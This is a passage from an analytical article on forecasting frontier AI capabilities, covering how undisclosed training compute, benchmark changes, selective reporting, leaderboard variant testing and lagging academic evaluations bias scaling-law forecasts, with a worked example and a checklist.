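Catch-up rates are useful for estimating how soon smaller developers will be able to afford what only the largest can do today. They do not belong in this calculation if the forecast is about the best model three years from now.

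The last row matters to forecasters who start from a scaling law for transformers, because such a law already includes the transformer's steeper exponent. Multiplying the compute in that law by a rate of progress measured against LSTMs counts the benefit of the exponent twice.

Whitfill's bias has a less obvious consequence. In his formulas, the errors in the two coefficients cancel exactly when datasets keep growing at their past rate:

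estimated b × (estimated rate + g) = b × (r + g)

A forecast that takes both coefficients from the same fit can therefore predict future losses correctly even if it attributes far too much or too little of the improvement to algorithms. If it instead takes the rate from Ho's fit and the exponent from Hoffmann's experiments, the errors no longer offset each other. In the example with k = −0.25, the logarithm of the predicted loss would then fall a third too fast.

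The balance also fails if the growth of training data slows. With the same k and no further growth in data, the original fit would predict improvement 25% faster than better methods alone could deliver. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale dependence, the error would be larger still, because much of what looked like algorithmic progress would stop when compute stopped growing.

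## What the public record of frontier AI leaves out

Extending a scaling law to frontier models requires each model's score and training compute. Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used. The scores they have come mostly from developers, who can choose what to release, and from academic papers, which usually test older models.

### Undisclosed compute

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained model. For each system, Costa looked for an estimate of training compute and a time horizon measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working hours, that a system completes half the time.

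| Available for the system | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

An analyst could plot time horizon against compute for only seven systems. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for their importance and partly to suit the planned forecast, so these shares do not describe frontier AI as a whole.

Other audits find poor disclosure too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of that drop may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, but some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

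Open weights do not guarantee disclosure either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases of downloadable models and found that only two met the index's standard for reporting final training compute. For some of the others, developers reported a compute budget or chip-hours but gave too little detail about how they calculated the figure.

Costa argues that disclosure of training compute depends on the company, the date and whether the weights are open. If so, the gaps are not random, and dropping the systems without compute data could bias the results. An analyst can in principle adjust for these causes by comparing models from the same company and period, but this requires some disclosed values in each group, and Costa's sample has none for the closed releases of 2026. The adjustment also fails if companies are more secretive about unusually efficient models,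 because outsiders cannot observe the efficiency of a model whose compute is undisclosed.

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and closed developers score 5 points higher than open ones at the same compute. Closed developers disclose their models at 10^23 and 10^24 operations, which score 55 and 65, but not their larger ones. Open developers disclose models at 10^24 and 10^25 operations, which score 60 and 70. A line fitted to these four points rises by only 7.5 points per tenfold increase. It predicts 77.5 for a closed model at 10^26 operations, but the true score would be 85. If companies were instead withholding expensive models that scored lower than expected, the line would be too steep.

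Analysts can try to fill the gaps with estimates. Epoch AI takes compute figures from publications where it can, and otherwise estimates them from a model's architecture and data or from the hardware and training time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relies on a third party's estimates of model size and training data for large proprietary models. Its main patterns did not change when it left those models out.

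Errors in estimated compute flatten the fitted curve. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

fitted slope = true slope × s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of true compute across models, and e is the standard deviation of the errors on the same scale. Suppose that estimates are typically off by a factor of two. If the models' compute typically varies by a factor of ten, the slope comes out 8% too flat. If it varies by only a factor of three or so, as it might among leading models, the slope is about 27% too flat.

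The search for large models can bias the curve in the other direction. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to look for language models that might have taken more than 10^25 operations to train. This method is sensible, but it could easily miss a huge model with poor scores.

A model's release date is a poor substitute for its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, which broke the pattern of earlier GPT models. Even a rough official bound on compute would help more than a release date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. An analyst can include such a model in a fit by treating its compute as an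 unknown value below the bound.

### Tests that change

Even with both numbers for every model, the analyst would have trouble if the test changed partway through. METR has replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rise 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At the central estimate, a 16-fold increase on the old version corresponds to a 28-fold increase on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without converting them would see an apparent acceleration at the join even if the models were improving at the same rate as before.

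Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU, the broad exam, and a harder successor called MMLU-Pro. When scores are percentages, the new test appears to widen the gaps between models by a factor of 1.312. When scores are log odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), the factor is 0.976, so the gaps barely change. Only six models had taken both tests, and Costa estimates that comparisons like these would need about 23 to 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10% widening.

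The measurements also come from very few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in either could affect them all. An analyst who treated them as independent would get intervals that are too narrow. Costa does not blame METR for this and points out that its careful documentation made the audit possible. But nobody else runs a comparable programme that could reveal METR's errors.

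### Experiments that stay inside companies

In medicine, the missing studies are mostly failures. AI companies also have reasons to hide their successes, since publishing a training method that makes loss fall faster with compute would help competitors. Leaving out failures makes public scaling curves too optimistic, but leaving out successes has the opposite effect, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

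There is some evidence of hidden successes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models. A curve fitted only to released models would therefore lag behind the best existing models.

OpenAI published its internal pretraining losses in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. A smooth trend through release dates would have missed both the plateau and the jump. This pattern may be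 partly an artefact, because OpenAI had little held-out text to measure loss on and changed how its models split text into tokens.

Kaplan replied by publishing Claude's loss curves and arguing that much of what makes models capable does not show up in their loss. IT之家 reports his comparison of several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks.

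| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding successful answers or actions. Outsiders rarely know how much compute this training used. If reinforcement learning compute tends to grow with pretraining compute, a fit against pretraining compute alone will be too steep.

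Some internal results become public in a form that analysts can't use. A slide attributed to Anthropic's presentation to investors plots improvements in training efficiency from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis has no numbers. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Jacob Coxon, who says he recently resigned from the company, took the slide to show that efficiency gains are accelerating. Omar Khattab of MIT thought it conveyed nothing, because a footnote calls the points approximate and purely illustrative. Thariq, a former Anthropic employee, replied that such footnotes are standard legal language. Even if he is right, an analyst can't use a curve without units in a fit, and companies have an incentive to show investors their most impressive trends.

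### Choosing the benchmark and the model variant

Developers write the reports on their own models, so they can leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice. It also notes that Google's paper on its Gemini models reported 71.8% on MMLU, while outside testers got 65.22%.

A developer can also test many variants of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 over the three months that the study tracked, and academic labs tested none.

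Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of publishing only the best of several variants. With 20 variants, the best scored about 50 points above the family's average. The researchers also ran two small tests on the real site.

| What they submitted | Scores | Gap | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model | 1052 and 1069 | 17 | 4 |
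| Two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model | 1059 and 1097 | 38 | 9 |

The first gap is well within the margin of error, and the second is about twice its standard error. So a developer could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score, though the gain in points from only two copies is modest.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary and put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that the boost disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also said any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

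The two estimates probably measure different things. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulation's 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants. LMArena's figure implies about 5 points. LMArena's calculation covers only chance variation in the votes, whereas the simulation can also include real differences between variants, which would remain if new votes were collected.

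Reporting only the best of several model variants distorts a scaling curve even when the differences between the variants are real. A company that picks the best of 27 variants gets a higher score than one that submits its only model, and an analyst who does not know about the selection will attribute the gain to something else. Large companies tend to have more compute and also test more variants, so the fitted curve will probably be too steep.

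Private testing also gives developers user prompts to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the result may not apply to live votes, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge.

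The Llama 4 model on the LMArena leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine how the number of hidden variants affects a claim that one developer's model beats another's. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so testing them offers fewer chances for a lucky score than testing the same number of unrelated models. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

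If all the variants are equally good, the average inflation from picking the best of 27 is about

2.0 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error of each score and ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. Yang and Chen estimate ρ for one family of models at 0.46 if they treat the individual questions as a random sample, and at 0.92 if they treat whole exam subjects that way. With a standard error of one percentage point, the inflation is 1.5 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

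They then checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next-ranked model from a different developer. For 391 of these, the gap was too small to be statistically significant even if there were no hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant, but by the simplest calculation it remains so only if its developer tested no more than 13 to 17 hidden variants, or no more than eight by a more cautious calculation. Nobody knows how many it tested. For most neighbouring models, ordinary noise is therefore a bigger problem than hidden selection. A scaling curve averages out much of that noise, but not score inflation that grows with compute.

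### Academic papers that test old models

Academic researchers could provide independent scores, but many of the models they test are out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, to measure how far the most capable model in each paper was behind the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

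The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not disclose. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication.

| How they dated the tests | Median gap |
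|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but the papers it is based on may not be typical. Medical papers, for instance, state their test dates far more often than coding papers do. It seems safe to conclude that academic papers lag behind the frontier, but not that the typical lag is as large as 10 points.

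The gap also grew by about 4 points a year. If the best models improved by 12 points a year, the models in published papers would improve by only 8, and the slope of a curve of scores against publication date would be a third too low. An analyst can avoid this error by plotting scores against each model's release date or compute instead. A paper from 2026 that tests GPT-4o still provides a valid score for GPT-4o. Data on the newest models is still scarce, which makes the top of the curve uncertain.

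Papers often omit the details that this fix requires. Many refer to "ChatGPT" without giving a version. Where the full text was accessible, only 21% of papers on models with an optional reasoning mode state whether it was on. If some authors left it off, their scores understate what the newer models can do and make the curve too flat.

Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. They found no good evidence of this, so the lag does not seem to be concentrated in the negative papers.

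### Independent tests and inside access

An outside test with a fixed protocol prevents developers from withholding bad scores. GardenBench, for example, runs 11 sets of everyday tasks on leading models every day and publishes the results, for under $50 per run. In two weeks of testing, its top three models often swapped places, which suggests that a single score from launch day is noisy. More demanding tests are much harder to repeat. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. Outside testing also doesn't reveal training compute.

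Leaderboards have changed some of their rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This should remove most of the lucky votes, but developers may still test several variants, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently and a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Yang and Chen ask only for the number of candidates and a record that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results, which would be enough for an analyst to estimate the inflation.

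*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. Laws can help fill this gap. The EU's AI Act, according to the same paper, requires some disclosure for the models it covers.

Outside evaluators can see much more if a company gives them internal access. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

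Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. In its summary, available in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, METR explains that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

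Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This is a serious argument, since the results forecasters most want may also be the most useful to competitors.

Anthropic has since announced a separate programme of embedded evaluators, whose reports it cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. These evaluators might be able to help forecasters without revealing any methods. Outsiders could publish a prediction interval for the company's next model, and an evaluator could report only whether the internal result fell inside it.

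## From a fitted curve to a forecast

A scaling law contains no dates, so anyone using one to forecast frontier models has to estimate how much compute developers will use by a given date and multiply it by the expected algorithmic progress. The curve then gives a loss, which the forecaster converts into a benchmark score. The last step is to judge what that score means for real work. Each step introduces some error, and most of the errors multiply.

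### A worked forecast

Suppose the best model today scores 20% on a benchmark, and a forecaster wants to predict the best score in three years. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible.

As in the earlier example, training compute grows 64-fold, and the forecaster thinks that figure is right to within a factor of about three. Better methods multiply effective compute by another 3 each year, or 27 over three years, but the annual factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. Effective compute therefore grows about 1,700-fold, with a 95% interval of 170-fold to 18,000-fold.

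A score cannot pass 100%, so it is easier to work with log odds:

gain in log odds = G × b × k

G is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute, here 3.24. The exponent b describes how fast reducible loss falls as effective compute grows, and k is the gain in log odds for each tenfold cut in reducible loss. With b = 0.15 and k = 5, reducible loss falls to a third of its starting value and the log odds rise by 2.43, from −1.39 to 1.04, which corresponds to a score of 74%.

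When a forecaster multiplies independent quantities, the squares of their percentage errors roughly add to give the square of the product's percentage error. G is uncertain by 16%. The average exponent has a standard error of 0.01, but exponents differ between model families with a standard deviation of 0.03, so b is uncertain by 21% for a new family. The average k has a standard error of 0.5, and k differs between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is uncertain by 32% for a new benchmark. Together these make the gain uncertain by about 42%.

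Suppose that selection for steep curves raised the published average exponent from 0.12 to 0.15, and that the forecaster's correction for this has a standard error of 0.02. Suppose also that the log odds of success are on average one lower on real tasks than on the benchmark, and that this difference has a standard deviation of one across kinds of work.

| Sources of error that the forecaster includes | Central forecast | 95% interval |
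|---|---|---|
| Future compute | 74% | 66–80% |
| Also algorithmic progress | 74% | 57–86% |
| Also the errors in the average b and k | 74% | 54–89% |
| Also differences between families and between benchmarks | 74% | 35–97% |
| Also selective publication | 64% | 29–94% |
| Also the step from the benchmark to real tasks | 39% | 5–92% |

A forecaster who treats the new model as an average one would use the interval in the third row. If the fifth row is right, that nominal 95% interval contains the true score only about 55% of the time. Heterogeneity causes most of the widening, while selection mainly shifts the centre. The last row has little value as a forecast.

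The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but often they are not. For example, when an exponent and a rate of algorithmic progress come from the same fit, their errors partly cancel, so it is safer to take both from one source.

Predicting when AI will reach a given level, rather than what level it will reach by a given date, means dividing by a growth rate. The predicted date is very sensitive to that rate. A trillionfold increase in effective compute takes 20 years if it grows 4× a year and 11 years if it grows 12× a year.

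The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report from 2020. Cotra estimated how fast effective compute was growing and how much human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the premises were impressively correct but that the date is about twenty years too late.

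### Predicting loss

Loss is the easiest part of the chain to backtest, and predictions within one controlled setup are very accurate. The law in *Predict before you train* had an average error of 0.26% on its five held-out models. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a new formula to small language models and tested it on larger ones, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. The new formula's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's. The choice of formula changed the error fivefold even with nearly ideal data.

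In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues studied how far tiny models can predict larger ones. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With thorough tuning, the laws extrapolated well across an order of magnitude. Beyond that, sampling error dominated. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the limiting loss.

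Assumptions about the limiting loss can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer. If each design's curve was fitted with its own limiting loss, the design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at untested sizes, but if both curves shared a limit, it never caught up. The experiments on small models could not show which assumption was right.

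Even a correct loss forecast is not enough to forecast capability. As Lourie and colleagues stress, models with equal loss have equal capabilities only if the pretraining data stays fixed, and developers of frontier models keep changing their data and rarely describe it.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, offer a partial way around the problem. They trained 528 models on six datasets, some entirely code and others with none, and found that the losses on two datasets follow

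L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses of two models of the same size, each trained on the same amount of its own dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the limiting losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The relationship held for models trained with 20 times the largest compute in the fit. As few as eight runs on a new dataset were enough to improve predictions substantially. But someone still has to train those eight models, and an outsider can't do that on a company's private data.

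### Predicting benchmark scores

The first systematic backtests of benchmark scores date from 2024 and cover models that are now long out of date. That year, Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute across many public models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that Owen successfully predicted aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. The result for individual tasks agrees with the later finding that only 39% of downstream tasks scaled predictably.

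In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also from 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto condensed the standard benchmark scores of 77 models into three numbers per model, which captured about 97% of the variation, and used those numbers in place of compute. They fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks that had seemed to improve suddenly with scale. These predictions were far more accurate than those based on compute.

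They also published their curves in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By September they had 20 new models to test, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves predicted these well too. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not exist yet.

However, the method predicts a model's score on a hard task from the same model's scores on easier ones, so somebody has to build and test the model first. It does not predict future compute or algorithmic progress, which account for much of the uncertainty in a dated forecast.

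*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) later reported less favorable results when it applied observational scaling laws to 19 held-out subtasks. The laws' average squared error was 62% higher on test data than on training data, compared with 34% higher for the paper's own model of underlying abilities.

How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, would solve problems. The forecasts were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute. Choshen and colleagues found errors of 15% to 37% when they extrapolated a long way to predict OPT-175B's loss. The worked example above extrapolates 1,700-fold.

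Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score at a given time, which is closer to what most people want to know. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to the earlier models and using it to predict the scores of the next group. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a Chatbot Arena rating or the main factor behind a model's benchmark scores, and then used it to predict the score. The table gives the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1.

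| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the main benchmark factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used release dates and was typically off by eight percentage points. Release date probably did well because it stands in for both compute and better AI methods. This is convenient when compute is secret, but a trend over time will fail if either compute or AI methods start to advance at a different pace. The test also covered only short forecast periods, some of them two months long, and few models in each period were at the frontier.

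In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena route to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected models with the best available tools and prompts to score 87% in January 2026 and 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval for the 90% date from October 2025 to September 2027. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 93.9%. The forecast looks good on this evidence, but one result is a weak test of an interval nearly two years wide.

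On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the forecast interval for when AI would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range reflects the forecast's uncertainty, but it is too wide to plan around.

The setup used to run a model can matter more than the choice of forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. An analyst who pools published scores without recording the setup could easily mistake that 29-point gap for progress.

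In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent backtest on thousands of open-weight models. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary for difficult mathematics kept rising over time.

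An error of two points either way is large when the target is 2%, because it allows anything from no models above the boundary to twice as many as intended. The fitted curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that the boundary is stable from one quarter to the next, but they tested only levels of compute that both periods covered, so it isn't evidence about larger models.

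Forecasts are also less accurate for new model families. Hu and colleagues found that, even with the true future losses, S-shaped curves had errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones. A frontier forecast involves both new families and unknown losses.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Individual benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because models soon reach the top of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, with

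score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models do not need to have taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The fit covers 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's progress is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

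The paper also includes a backtest, in which a line fitted to the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The paper calls the date a deliberately pessimistic choice because it falls right at the start of the shift to reasoning models.

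A separate fit that lets the growth rate change once puts the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. Both rates lie outside the 95% interval for the single trend. That interval describes how precisely the data determine one average slope, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the slope will change again. Over three years, the two rates lead to capabilities one unit apart, which is a fortyfold difference in time horizon by the paper's conversion.

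Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% in April 2024. This result calls for some caution, because the detection method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when tested on simulated data that had none. But more recent evidence also points to an acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, argues that Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend on the same kind of index in 2026.

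### Intervals that allow for breaks

Most fitted scaling laws give a single curve with no indication of how wrong it might be. Bayesian methods produce a distribution of predictions by combining the data with prior assumptions about which curves are plausible. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built their assumptions into 1.6 million artificial curves, some of which fall smoothly, some bend, and some rise for a while before falling again. They trained a neural network on these curves to predict a distribution for the rest of a curve from its start.

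On real curves from image tasks, the network's average error was 0.028 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.041 for the best conventional formula. On curves that rise partway through, the network's error was 0.034 and the formula's was 0.047. The network also assigned higher probability to the observed results than most of the other Bayesian methods did.

However, when an artificial curve was falling where the data stopped, Lee and colleagues never let it break afterwards. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseeable break, so allowing for one would make the predictions too vague. That is sensible for planning a training run, but it excludes unforeseeable breaks, which have been the most important risk in forecasts of the whole field over several years.

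A forecaster can add that risk back manually. If a change that doubles the pace of progress has a 20% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one such change in three years is 49%. Nobody knows the right percentage, but it is surely not zero, which is what a forecaster assumes by extrapolating a single fitted curve.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

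Todd's own forecast was also too slow. He estimated that if the trend continued, models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. That is a huge miss in percentage points but not necessarily in time. The gap is 3.5 in log odds, so the forecast was 21 months behind if log odds were rising by two a year, and less than 11 months behind if they were rising by four.

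AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress through 2027, is one of the exceptions to the pattern Todd describes, in which almost everyone expected too little. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

Correcting for publication bias would probably not have prevented most of these errors. The usual concern is that unpublished failures make results look too good, and lowering the exponents to correct for that would have made forecasts that were already too low even lower. Correcting for a fixed selection threshold could have helped, because such a threshold makes the published curve too flat. But nobody has shown that this flattening caused the low forecasts, and many of them probably did not use a curve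 fitted across published studies.

Allowing for heterogeneity would have been more useful. In the worked example, it raised the top of the interval from 89% to 97%. Wider intervals would have made the fast outcomes less surprising without changing anyone's central forecast.

Much of the remaining error seems to come from changes in how developers build and use models. Pimpale and colleagues warned in early 2025 that nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and that longer reasoning when models are used might make their forecasts too conservative. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But the estimated break came several months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole explanation.

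No correction can recover the effect of a method that nobody has tried yet. If a company has tried the method and kept its success secret, the information exists, but a correction for unpublished failures will not recover it. Even a perfectly measured slope from before April 2024 would have predicted only about half of the later pace.

### Which quantity to forecast

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Jared Kaplan objected in December that loss misses much of a model's capability, and that perplexity is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

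Loss appeals to forecasters because it follows smooth curves. But in Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss and very different capability scores, so even a perfect forecast of loss can be a poor predictor of capability. The finding that equal loss means equal capability concerns pretraining on fixed data, so it doesn't cover differences that come from later reinforcement learning.

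Loss is still the right quantity to forecast for a developer planning a pretraining run. For most outside forecasts, a composite of many benchmarks is better. It includes the effects of later training, outsiders can measure it without knowing a model's compute, and it does not reach its ceiling as quickly as a single test. But a composite score of 160 has no obvious practical meaning, so a forecast meant to guide a decision should also name a specific task, with the tools and time allowed, and accept a wider interval.

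Companies would have a reason to optimise against any measure used to limit AI, so the measure would also have to keep working when they did. A measure could forecast well for years and stop working as soon as a rule depended on it.

### A checklist

| Question to ask about the forecast | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What exactly does it predict? | It predicts loss, but the conclusion is about real work |
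| How did the analyst choose the studies? | Only studies that reported a clean scaling law could enter |
| Do the published scores come from comparable setups? | The analyst did not record prompts, tools or reasoning time |
| How far does it extrapolate? | The target uses over 100 times the compute of any model in the fit |
| Do the exponent and the rate of algorithmic progress come from the same fit? | The analyst combined the most convenient figure from each of two papers |
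| Does the interval apply to a new model? | It is a confidence interval for an average |
| Which kind of selection does the correction assume? | The analyst tried only one kind, or did not say which way it moved the forecast |
| Did the backtest withhold both later and larger models? | It covered a few months, or only levels of compute already in the data |
| Did the method beat a simple baseline? | Nobody compared it with a plain trend over release dates |
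| Does it allow for a change of pace? | One slope covers the past and the future |
| Did the forecaster publish it before the results were known? | The forecaster chose the formula after seeing the outcome |
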